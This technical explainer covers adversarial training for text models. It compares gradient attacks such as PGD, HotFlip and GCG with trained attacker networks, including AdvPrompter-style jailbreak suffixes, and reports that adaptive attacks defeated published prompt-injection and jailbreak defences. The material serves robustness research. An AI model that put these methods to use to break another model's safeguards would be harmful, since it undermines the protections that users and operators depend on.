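# Learned attackers and gradient attacks in the adversarial training of sequence models

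## Adversarial training and two ways to make its attacks

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to mislead. A developer alters the model's training inputs to make it fail, then trains it to give the right output anyway. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists it among three classes of defence that have held up against deliberately altered inputs. The other two give mathematical guarantees, but only for limited kinds of model or alteration. Most of the early work was on image classifiers. Researchers later applied the method to sequence models, which are neural networks, such as translators and language models, that read or write an ordered series of tokens. These models brought their own difficulties.

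A developer can compute each altered input from the model's own gradients, or train a second network alongside the model to produce them. The second network takes extra work to build and run, so it matters how much robustness it adds and where any gain comes from.

### From a sentence to a gradient

A classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative should label "the film was dull" as negative. It first splits the sentence into four tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then replaces each token with its embedding, the vector of numbers that represents that token inside the model. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked a classifier of this sort that had a dictionary of 10,000 words and used 128 numbers per word. With embeddings of that size, the example sentence enters the model as 4 × 128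 = 512 numbers.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If the right answer is "negative" and the model gives it a probability of 90%, the loss is about 0.11. At 20%, the loss is about 1.61.

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change, showing how fast the loss would rise or fall with a small change in that number. Ordinary training computes the slopes for the model's parameters and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. An attacker with access to the model can compute slopes for the 512 input numbers in the same way and adjust those numbers to raise the loss. The resulting change to the input is called a perturbation.

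### The min-max formula

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses. For a training set of n examples it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta_i\in\Delta}\ \mathrm{loss}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here x is an input, y its right answer, f the model and θ the model's parameters. δ is the perturbation, and Δ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The plus sign means addition for images and embeddings, but for edited text it is only shorthand for "x after the edit".

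The inner problem in the formula is to find, for one example and a fixed model, the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. For "the film was dull", whose label stays "negative" throughout, this means finding the small shift of the 512 numbers that pushes the model furthest towards "positive". The outer problem is the training itself, which adjusts θ to reduce the average loss on these worst cases.

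If the loss is small for every perturbation in Δ, no allowed attack can succeed. Training does not provide this guarantee, because nobody can check every perturbation. Each training run instead uses an attack to approximate the inner maximum, then lowers the loss on the perturbations the attack finds.

In the outer step, developers update the model using the gradient of the loss at the perturbed input. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the perturbation is the worst one allowed, but neither condition holds exactly for neural networks. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked examples still fell steadily if the network was large enough. Small networks trained against a strong attack learned to give the same answer for every input.

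### A fresh computation or a shared network

A gradient attack solves the inner problem separately for each example. It computes the gradient and moves the input, often several times, then discards the result, so it starts from scratch even when the same example comes up again. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports that training with N steps in the inner search usually takes roughly N times as long.

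A learned attacker is a network with its own parameters, φ, that takes in an example and outputs a perturbation. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, set out this alternative for image classifiers. The search for a separate δ for each example gives way to a search for one φ that serves them all:

$$\max_{\phi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \mathrm{loss}\big(f_\theta(x_i+g_\phi(x_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

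The model's parameters θ are still updated to lower this loss, while φ is updated to raise it. Joint training does both in one run. The hope is to amortise the work of finding attacks, by training one network to solve many similar problems instead of solving each from scratch. Jiang and colleagues argue that a shared attacker can learn structure that good perturbations have in common, which a separate search for each example cannot carry over to the next. In film reviews, it might learn that the adjective after "was" usually decides the label. Joint training does not guarantee less computation, though, because the model changes with every update and the attacker has to adapt to it.

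The two approaches can be combined. Jiang and colleagues built one attacker that takes only the image as input and another that also takes the model's gradient at that image. The second attacker is learned but still needs a gradient computation for every example.

There is a limit on what a learned attacker can add, and it follows directly from the formulas. Whatever g outputs for an example is one of the allowed perturbations, so its loss there cannot exceed the maximum over all of them:

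$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{loss}\big(f_\theta(x_i+g_\phi(x_i)),y_i\big)\ \le\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta_i\in\Delta}\mathrm{loss}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)$$

A learned attacker cannot beat an exact solution of the inner problem over the same set of allowed attacks, Δ. It can beat a gradient search that stops short of the maximum, or match that search with less computation. It can also use a different Δ, for instance by writing whole passages of text where the gradient attack only makes small changes to embeddings. In that case, comparing the two methods partly means comparing their sets of allowed attacks.

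How much room this leaves depends on how good the gradient search already is. For images it seems to be very good. Mądry and colleagues restarted a multi-step gradient attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the losses it reached were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They could not rule out rare perturbations with much higher loss, but gradient methods did not find any. For language models, however, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) still describes gradient attacks as unreliable when they must end in real text.

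### Why text is harder than images

An image is a grid of numbers, so changing those numbers slightly still produces an image. Text is made of discrete words, so a small change to the embedding of "dull" almost always produces a vector that doesn't correspond to any word.

Papernot and colleagues ran into this problem. Their gradient gave a direction in which to move each embedding, but only 10,000 points in the space were real words, so they chose the dictionary word whose direction from the original word best matched the gradient's. Changing about 9 words per review, in reviews averaging 71 words, made the classifier wrong on all 2,000 training reviews, but the edits were crude. In "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", for example, the program replaced "I" with "Excellent".

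Searching over real words directly takes a lot of computation. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* that a sentence of m words with n candidate substitutes for each has (n+1)^m versions. With ten candidates per word, "the film was dull" has 14,641 versions, and a 71-word review has about 10^74.

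Attacks on text take one of two forms. A continuous attack adds a perturbation to the embeddings, and the result need not correspond to any text. This suits gradient methods well, but the model trains on inputs that no user could type. A discrete attack consists of real tokens. Many discrete attacks are search attacks, which repeatedly propose, test and revise a text without using gradients or training the attacker.

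The other difficulty is that changing a word can change the right answer. If an attack turns "the film was dull" into "the film was dreary", the label should stay negative, and a model that switches to positive has made an error. But if the attack writes "the film was delightful", the model is right to switch, and adversarial training would penalize it for doing so because the formula keeps the original label y. The problem is worse in translation, where the right output is itself a sentence and even a harmless synonym in the source may call for a different word in the target.

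Attacks change the correct label of a text often enough to matter. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on text classifiers, includes one that changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic". Five raters judged each of 5,581 attacked texts from the collection, and 67.6% of the texts kept their original label. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to label reviews before and after word-level attacks. The readers gave the original label to 71.86% of the attacked texts. The paper concludes that 28% of the attacks altered what readers understood. That figure is somewhat too high, because readers matched the official label on only 88.78% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks lowered agreement by about 17 points. The effect varied widely by attack. For two of the nine attacks, readers agreed with the original label only 55.4% of the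 time, which is close to chance, while for four others they agreed about as often as on unaltered text.

Wrong labels of this kind may reduce a model's accuracy. Altinisik and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language model, on film reviews altered by word substitution, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by up to 1.7 percentage points. They attribute the fall to substitutions that changed the meaning but not the label. Training on perturbed embeddings raised accuracy by 1.3 points. But a continuous attack may also change the meaning. A reader can't judge whether a shifted vector still means "dull", so a limit on the size of the shift has to replace the reader's judgement.

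### Testing robustness

Accuracy on clean (unaltered) inputs is the first thing to measure, because a defence can easily reduce it. The wide image network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network still got 45.8% right under a 20-step gradient attack.

Studies of text more often report the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack achieves its aim. A lower rate means a more robust model. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show how much the rate depends on how successes are counted. An attack that works once in a hundred tries has a success rate of 1% if each case gets one try, and 98% if each gets 392 tries and a single success is enough. They found a published comparison of two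 attacks in which one was counted this way over 392 tries and the other got a single try. The rate also depends on the judge that decides what counts as success. In their worked example, two models with the same true rate of 50% score 46% and 60% under a judge that is 80% accurate on both, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each.

The result also depends on which attack the tester uses. A static attack, usually a stock list of harmful prompts, is fixed in advance without regard to the model under test. An adaptive attack is optimised against that particular model. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, gives its adaptive attacker up to ten rounds of queries to the defended system, with feedback after each. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points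 out that an attacker who reads the responses can learn where a defence fails. A held-out attack is a kind of attack that was not used in training, and it may be static or adaptive.

Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than static ones. Nasr and colleagues adaptively attacked 12 published defences for language models, most of which had reported attack success near zero. Success rose above 90% for most of them. One defence trained a model to resist prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the model reads are meant to divert it from its user's task. Static attacks succeeded against this defence 2% of the time, and an adaptive search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Even these results may overstate how well the defences work. On a subset of cases where the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, human attackers between them succeeded every time.

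The training-based defences in that study had mostly used attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues argue that only attacks optimised inside the training loop have given meaningful robustness, and only against the space of attacks used in the loop. Their evidence comes from images, so it is not yet clear how far it applies to text.

Adversarial training needs a sufficiently strong attack. Wong and colleagues trained an image classifier against a one-step gradient attack. It was 85.18% accurate on clean images but 0.00% accurate under a 50-step attack with the same limit on perturbation size. Starting the one-step attack from a random point raised accuracy under the 50-step attack to 44.01%, but making the step too large reduced it to zero again. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) tracks such a collapse during training. Around the thirteenth pass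 through the data, accuracy against the one-step training attack suddenly jumped, while accuracy against a ten-step attack fell sharply. The likely reason, according to Mądry and colleagues, is that a one-step attack produces a narrow range of perturbations, and a network can learn to resist only those.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, offers a formula that shows why passing such a test is worth so little. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial of a test breaks an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it breaks a safe one. After n independent trials without a failure, the odds that the model is unsafe change by the factor

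$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^{n}$$

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one clean trial cuts the odds ninefold. If the two rates are equal, the odds stay the same however many trials there are. The training attack is close to the second case, because a model that has merely adjusted to it withstands it about as well as a robust model does.

In text, a held-out attack can even reverse the conclusion about whether adversarial training helps. Altinisik and colleagues tested a version of BERT that they had trained on gradient perturbations of its embeddings. On short film reviews, this training lowered the success rate from 33.8% to 20.9% for an attack that uses the loss gradient to choose which words to swap. But it raised the success rate from 82.1% to 87.8% for TextFooler, a search attack that finds the most influential words by deleting them.

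When a learned attacker's success rate falls during joint training, the model may have become robust, or the attacker may have stopped finding new attacks. Distinguishing between these requires an attack that was not part of training, optimised from scratch against the finished model.

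## How gradient attacks on text are computed

Every gradient attack on text starts with a forward pass, which runs the sentence through the model and computes the loss. A backward pass then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input embeddings. Some attacks use this gradient to shift the embeddings directly, while others use it to estimate which replacement word would increase the loss the most. Since training repeats the attack on every example, the number of passes largely determines which attacks are practical.

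### One step along the gradient

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method for images. It treats the loss near an input x as a straight-line function of the perturbation δ, where g is the gradient at x:

$$\mathrm{loss}(x+\delta)\approx \mathrm{loss}(x)+g\cdot\delta$$

If no input number may change by more than ε, the best choice under this approximation is to move every number by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

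$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

For an input of two numbers, with a gradient of (0.6, 0.8) and ε = 0.5, the perturbation is (0.5, 0.5) and the estimated rise in loss is 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.8) = 0.7. The rise grows with the number of values in the input, so many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. The method finds the worst allowed perturbation exactly for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, but only approximately for a neural network.

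Random noise of the same size has much less effect on the loss, because the changes that raise it mostly cancel those that lower it. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, a handwritten-digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of attacked images. Training on sign-method attacks reduced this to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same size on every pixel only reduced it to 86.2%.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, brought the one-step attack to text by applying it to word embeddings. They limited the length of the whole perturbation instead of the change in each number:

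$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

For the same gradient and ε, this gives (0.3, 0.4) and an estimated rise of 0.5. It concentrates the change on the words the loss is most sensitive to, whereas the sign method changes every word's embedding by the same amount.

The perturbation is added to embeddings that the model learns, so training could make the embeddings so large that a perturbation of length ε has almost no effect. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance.

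### Several shorter steps

A single long step relies on slopes measured at the starting point, and these may be wrong further away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps and measures the slopes again after each one. For embeddings, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, write the update as:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\!\left(\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\lVert g(\delta_t)\rVert}\right)$$

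Here α is the step size, g(δ_t) is the gradient at the current perturbed input, and Π is the projection, which shrinks the perturbation back to length ε if it has grown longer than that. Mądry and colleagues' version for images uses the sign of the gradient for each step.

Suppose ε is 0.5, α is 0.4 and the first gradient is again (0.6, 0.8). The first step gives (0.24, 0.32). If the gradient at that point is (1, 0), the second step leads to (0.64, 0.32), which has length 0.72. The projection shrinks it to length 0.5, at about (0.45, 0.22). The one-step attack would have stopped at (0.3, 0.4) because it uses only the first gradient.

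PGD seems to search small regions of embedding space reliably. Zhu and colleagues ran it from 100 random starting points on versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with perturbations of up to 1% of the size of the sentence's embeddings. It reached almost the same loss each time. A learned attacker limited to the same small perturbations would therefore improve little on a long PGD search. But training uses much shorter searches. Qiu, Zhang and Zhou (2021) chose two or three steps for their four datasets in *Improving Gradient-based Adversarial Training for Text Classification by Contrastive Learning and Auto-Encoder*.

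### Reusing the inner steps

Ordinary PGD training runs K forward and backward passes to find a perturbation and one more to update the model. The first K backward passes could also produce gradients for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation. Zhu and colleagues' FreeLB method uses these gradients, unlike ordinary PGD training.

It starts from a small random perturbation. Each forward and backward pass then does two jobs: its parameter gradient goes into a running average, and its input gradient moves the perturbation one PGD step. After K passes, FreeLB updates the model once, with learning rate τ:

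$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\tau\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{loss}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_t),y\big)$$

The model trains on K perturbations of each sentence, from the random starting point to the result of K−1 steps. An earlier method, FreeAT, updates the model after every step, so each of its perturbations is slightly out of date, having been computed for the model before the latest update.

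Dropout causes a similar mismatch because it switches off random parts of the network at each pass during training, so successive PGD steps would attack different networks. FreeLB keeps the same parts switched off for all K steps. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, this raised RoBERTa's median score from 69.31 to 71.12, compared with 67.57 for ordinary training.

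FreeLB also raised BERT's overall score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, from 78.3 to 79.4. Zhu and colleagues measured robustness by using a 2,000-step PGD attack to find the largest rise in loss near each sentence. On a paraphrase test, the median rise was 0.0102 after ordinary training, 0.0057 after PGD training and 0.0036 after FreeLB. On CoLA, PGD training made the model much less robust than ordinary training did, while FreeLB made it more robust. These attacks all perturbed embeddings, so the results don't show how the models would handle altered text.

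### From shifted embeddings back to words

Miyato and colleagues presented their method only as a way to improve accuracy on ordinary text. They did not call it a defence, because perturbed embeddings match no real words and an attacker presumably has no access to the embeddings.

Zhu and colleagues argue that an attacker on embeddings is strictly stronger than one on text, because it can make changes that no text could produce. This is true only if the allowed region also contains the word swaps that a text attacker could make. If two words' embeddings are 0.5 apart and training allows perturbations of length up to 0.2, training never includes a change as large as that swap.

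One remedy is to point the perturbations towards real words. In *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) find the ten nearest words to each word in the sentence and compute a unit vector towards each. The perturbation is a sum of these vectors, weighted using the gradient. A large weight suggests a replacement word, although the perturbed embedding can still fall between words.

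Qiu and colleagues trained a model to recover the original words from perturbed embeddings, and its mistakes sometimes produced new attack sentences. In one film review, "might" became "would" and "intermittent" became "occasional". The meaning hardly changed, but a classifier that had rated the original as negative rated the new version as positive. Some continuous attacks therefore correspond to real text, but Qiu and colleagues give only examples and do not report how often this happens.

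### Swapping tokens by a linear estimate

An attack can avoid the problem by choosing among real tokens from the start. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) showed how to do this with one gradient. They represent each token as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Looking up an embedding is equivalent to multiplying this vector by the embedding table (*ADAPT*, 2026). The backward pass can therefore give a slope for every token in the vocabulary at every position, including tokens that are not in the sentence.

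The estimated effect of replacing token a with token b is the slope for b minus the slope for a. In terms of embeddings, this equals

$$\Delta\,\mathrm{loss}\approx\big(e(b)-e(a)\big)\cdot g$$

where e(a) and e(b) are the two embeddings and g is the gradient at that position. One forward and one backward pass are enough to rank every possible single swap. Testing them all directly would take a forward pass for each. For "the film was dull" and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that is almost 40,000 passes.

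HotFlip mainly changed single characters. In one news story, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched a classifier's answer from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. Training on such changes protected against them better than training on perturbed embeddings did. A stronger version of HotFlip succeeded 98.16% of the time against an ordinary classifier, 87.43% after training on perturbed embeddings and 69.32% after training on HotFlip's changes. This comparison favours HotFlip because the training and the test used similar attacks.

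An attacker can use the same estimate with a different loss to cause a particular mistake. In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) garbled the German word "Psychotherapeut" so that the translation model wrote "psychopath". *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies the same estimate to a model's written reasoning, to find the token changes that would most harm another model trained on that text.

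### Doubly adversarial inputs

The linear estimate doesn't account for meaning. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) used it without restrictions to alter the French for "Why do this?" and got the equivalent of "building do this?".

Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, use a language model to keep the replacements plausible. Their algorithm attacks the source sentence as follows:

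1. Run a forward and backward pass on the original sentence and its correct translation, which gives a gradient for each source token.
2. Pick some of the source tokens at random. Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant (2021), in *Masked Adversarial Generation for Neural Machine Translation*, give the share as 15%. Cheng and colleagues used 15% for their smaller English–German model and 25% for the others.
3. For each chosen token, have a language model that reads the words on both sides list the ten most probable tokens for that position, and remove the original from the list.
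4. Replace the token with the candidate whose embedding shift has the highest cosine with the gradient.

The cosine measures how closely two directions agree, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. For a token x_i with gradient g_i and candidate list V_i, the choice is:

$$x_i'=\arg\max_{x\in V_i}\ \frac{\big(e(x)-e(x_i)\big)\cdot g_i}{\lVert e(x)-e(x_i)\rVert\,\lVert g_i\rVert}$$

Suppose the current embedding is (1, 0), the gradient is (0.6, 0.8) and the language model lists two candidates:

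| Candidate embedding | Shift | Length of shift | Dot product with gradient | Cosine with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.3, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| (3, 0.2) | (2, 0.2) | 2.01 | 1.36 | 0.68 |

The cosine picks the first candidate, and the dot product picks the second. The dot product is HotFlip's estimate of the rise in loss, and it favours long jumps because it assumes a constant slope. The cosine depends only on direction, so it doesn't rely on that estimate far from the original word, but it can select a swap that has little effect. A candidate at (1.03, 0.04) would also have a cosine of 1, with an estimated rise in loss of only 0.05.

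The algorithm is "doubly" adversarial because it alters the earlier tokens of the translation as well as the source sentence. A translator produces one token at a time and takes the tokens it has already produced as input, but during training it normally receives the correct earlier tokens instead. Cheng and colleagues replace some of these, up to half in most of their models, using the same cosine rule and a new gradient computed with the altered source. They mostly choose positions that the translator links to the replaced source words. The candidate replacements come from an equal blend of a second language model and the translator's own predictions.

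The required translation stays the same throughout, so the model learns to translate an altered source correctly and to continue correctly after a wrong word in its own output. Cheng and colleagues regard the target-side changes as a defence, because source errors tend to cause output errors that then build up.

### Large jumps and simultaneous swaps

The linear estimate leaves out how the slopes change as the words change. A more accurate approximation includes this:

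$$\mathrm{loss}(x+\delta)\approx\mathrm{loss}(x)+\sum_i g_i\cdot\delta_i+\frac12\sum_i\sum_j\delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

Here δ_i is the shift in the embedding at position i, and H_ij describes how the gradient at position i changes when the embedding at position j moves. The terms with i = j grow with the square of the shift, so they matter most for replacements whose embeddings are far from the original. The terms with i ≠ j describe how a swap at one position changes the effect of a swap at another.

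In the example with two candidates, suppose the curvature term equals minus half the squared length of the shift. The short swap then raises the loss by 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, while the long swap lowers it by 0.66, even though its linear estimate was higher. PGD can reduce the error in the linear estimate by taking short steps and measuring the slopes again after each one, but a token swap has to cover the whole distance at once.

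Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou tested the gradient estimate in translation by changing one character in every word of their German test sentences and comparing the estimated rise in loss with the actual rise. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect match between the two orderings. The estimates also varied less than the true values. The gradient is therefore useful for ranking edits, but it often puts them in the wrong order.

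Image networks also deviate from the linear approximation. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more non-linearity in the direction of the sign-method attack than in random directions. The sign method can still fool a network, but its success doesn't show that its linear approximation is accurate.

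Michel and colleagues used the dot product but limited each swap to the ten nearest words, partly to keep the jumps short enough for the linear estimate to be valid. On one French–English translator, the unrestricted attack lowered a standard translation score by 25.6% and the restricted attack by 15.2%. The restricted attack preserved slightly more of the source sentence, scoring 77.6 out of 100 for similarity to the original, compared with 74.3 for the unrestricted attack. Some of the unrestricted attack's extra damage probably came from changing the sentence's meaning.

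The doubly adversarial algorithm selects all its source replacements independently, using one gradient computed before any word has changed. Two swaps that each raise the loss on their own may therefore cancel out when combined. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou call this kind of attack "one-shot" and describe it as less optimal than making one change at a time.

They also found that the gradient sometimes added little when the attack edited every word. They measured the damage on German text with BLEU, which scores a translation's overlap with a reference out of 100. Replacing characters at random gave a score of 6.87, and using the gradient lowered it to 4.50. But when the attack swapped neighbouring letters, random choices gave 4.74 and gradient-guided choices gave 4.94, so the random attack was slightly stronger. They attributed this to the translator's brittleness, and found a clearer advantage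 for the gradient when the attack had to remove or insert a particular word.

### Testing candidates before accepting them

An attack can account for interactions between swaps by making them one at a time. A greedy attack makes the best estimated swap, computes a new gradient for the altered sentence and repeats. A beam search does the same for several partly altered sentences at once and keeps the most promising ones. Each new gradient reflects the swaps already made, but the estimate for the next swap can still be wrong. *White-to-Black* (2019) therefore adds a forward pass to check the actual effect of candidate changes, which makes the search slower.

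Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from an initial prompt and uses gradient estimates to shortlist promising token replacements at each position. It then measures the true loss for each candidate with a forward pass and starts the next round from the best one. The result always consists of real tokens, but the basic procedure does not require them to form a sensible sentence.

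GCG's forward passes filter out candidates that only look good according to the gradient, but they can't recover a good candidate that never made the shortlist. *GlitchMiner* (2024) points out that the gradient estimate is most accurate near the original token, so it is least reliable for the distant tokens that a search over the whole vocabulary includes. Changing one token at a time can also miss pairs of swaps that only work together. Because of these gaps, a learned attacker has more room to improve on GCG than on PGD, which already searches well in a small region around an embedding.

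### Counting the passes

The table counts passes through the attacked model for one training example, including the pass that updates the model on the attacked input.

| Method | Forward and backward passes | Additional forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | None |
| One-step attack on embeddings | 2 | None |
| PGD with K steps | K + 1 | None |
| FreeLB with K steps | K | None |
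| One-shot token swaps | 2 | None |
| Greedy search for r swaps | r + 1 | None |
| Beam search for r swaps, keeping b versions | About br + 1 | None |
| Doubly adversarial inputs | 3 | None, but two language models also run |
| GCG with T rounds and B candidates per round | T + 1 | T × B |

Two of the doubly adversarial algorithm's three passes compute the source and target attacks. Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant note that each of the algorithm's two language models is about as large as the translator, so the passes through the translator are only part of the computation.

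With three steps, FreeLB needs three forward and backward passes per example and PGD needs four. A GCG attack with 100 rounds and 50 candidates per round would need 101 forward and backward passes, plus 5,000 forward-only passes. The forward-only passes within a round can run in parallel, but the rounds must run one after another.

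## How an attacker network is trained alongside the model

GCG needs thousands of passes to attack each prompt. An attacker network does most of its computation during training, and afterwards it generates an attack directly from the prompt. Training an attacker network is harder for text than for images because the network has to choose whole words, and the gradient it would normally learn from can't pass through that choice.

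### The attacker's objective

Let g_φ(x) now stand for a complete altered text instead of a shift to add to x. Joint training adjusts the attacker's parameters φ to solve:

$$\max_{\phi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathrm{loss}\big(f_\theta(g_\phi(x_i)),\,y_i\big)-\lambda\,c\big(x_i,\,g_\phi(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here c is a penalty for implausible text and λ sets its weight. The model trains on the same texts, often with unaltered examples mixed in.

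The penalty varies between attacks. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) trains an attacker to add a suffix to a harmful request so that a chatbot will comply. The penalty is the suffix's negative log-probability under a fixed language model. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) trains an attacker against a classifier of online reviews, and its penalty pushes the attacker to reproduce the original sentence and keep the average embedding close to the original's. Attacks on images or embeddings can do without a penalty, because the network's last layer can enforce the limit. Jiang and colleagues squash each output to between −1 and 1 and multiply it by ε.

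The weight λ can change which attack scores higher. Suppose an implausible text gives a loss of 2.0 and a penalty of 9, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 8,100. A more plausible text gives a loss of 1.2 and a penalty of 3, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 20. With λ = 0.1 they score 1.1 and 0.9, so the implausible text scores higher. With λ = 0.2 they score 0.2 and 0.6, so the plausible one does.

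A typical round of joint training has four steps:

1. The attacker alters a batch of examples.
2. The model processes the altered texts, which gives the loss.
3. With θ fixed, an update to φ raises the attacker's objective.
4. With φ fixed, an update to θ lowers the model's loss.

Neither network finishes training within a round, so the attacker is always slightly out of date. Jiang and colleagues update the two networks at different speeds, a technique they took from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces synthetic data and another tries to tell it from real data.

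Xu and colleagues depart from this scheme by keeping two copies of the classifier. They freeze one and train the attacker to fool it. The second copy learns from the attacks in separate defending steps. These steps also update the attacker, but with a loss that falls when the second copy is right, so the attacker never trains purely to fool the copy it is meant to strengthen.

### Passing a gradient through a choice of words

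Suppose an attacker is replacing "dull" in "the film was dull". It gives each candidate word a probability and picks one. As the attacker's parameters φ change, the probabilities change smoothly, but the chosen word stays the same until it switches to another. The gradient of the choice with respect to φ is therefore zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation provides no signal for updating the attacker.

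Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replace the choice with a smooth approximation. They start from an exact way to sample a word. For each word k with probability π_k, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute the noise g_k = −log(−log u). Adding the noise to log π_k and taking the word with the highest total selects each word with exactly its intended probability. The Gumbel-softmax then replaces "take the highest" with a set of weights:

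$$w_k=\frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_k+g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log\pi_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The temperature τ controls how sharp the choice is. The table works through one draw for three candidate words:

| Word | Probability | Log-probability | Noise | Total | Weight at τ = 10 | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dreary | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.20 | −0.49 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
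| slow | 0.3 | −1.20 | 1.10 | −0.10 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| flat | 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.30 | −1.91 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

"Slow" has the highest total, so an ordinary sample would be "slow". The model instead receives a weighted average of the three embeddings. At τ = 0.1 this average is almost exactly the embedding of "slow", while at τ = 10 it is a blend that matches no word. Every step is smooth, so the gradient of the model's loss can pass through the averaging weights to φ.

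A low temperature gives more realistic inputs but less reliable gradients. The slope of a word's weight with respect to its total is w(1−w)/τ. At τ = 0.1, the slope reaches 2.5 when two words tie and falls almost to zero when one word's total is much higher than the others, so the gradient depends heavily on the random noise. At τ = 1, the slope never exceeds 0.25. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training. Xu and colleagues found that 0.1 worked best for their attacker.

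The "straight-through" version gives the model the real word on the forward pass and uses the smooth weights only on the backward pass, so the gradient is for a slightly different calculation from the one the model ran. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) still treats Gumbel-softmax as the standard smooth approximation, and notes that discrete choices have no exact smooth equivalent.

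Long texts also cause a problem when the attacker writes one token at a time, because a change to an early token alters the context that every later token has to adapt to. Paulus and colleagues found such training too unstable to use. An attacker that only fills in blanked-out words, like Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant's masked generator for translation, has much less text to write.

### Rewarding attacks that work

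Reinforcement learning avoids the gradient through the words altogether. The attacker writes a real text z, the model responds, and the attacker receives a reward R(z), for instance 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. The update uses the identity

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}[R(z)]=\mathbb{E}\big[R(z)\,\nabla_\phi\log p_\phi(z)\big]$$

where p_φ(z) is the probability that the attacker writes z, and 𝔼 is the average over its possible outputs. In practice, the attacker makes the texts that earned a reward more likely.

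Suppose that only "slow" fools the classifier, for a reward of 1, and that the attacker picks it 30% of the time. Those draws raise the probability of "slow". The other 70% get a reward of 0, so they don't change the attacker. Subtracting the average reward of 0.3 makes every draw useful, because "slow" then counts as +0.7 and the other two words as −0.3.

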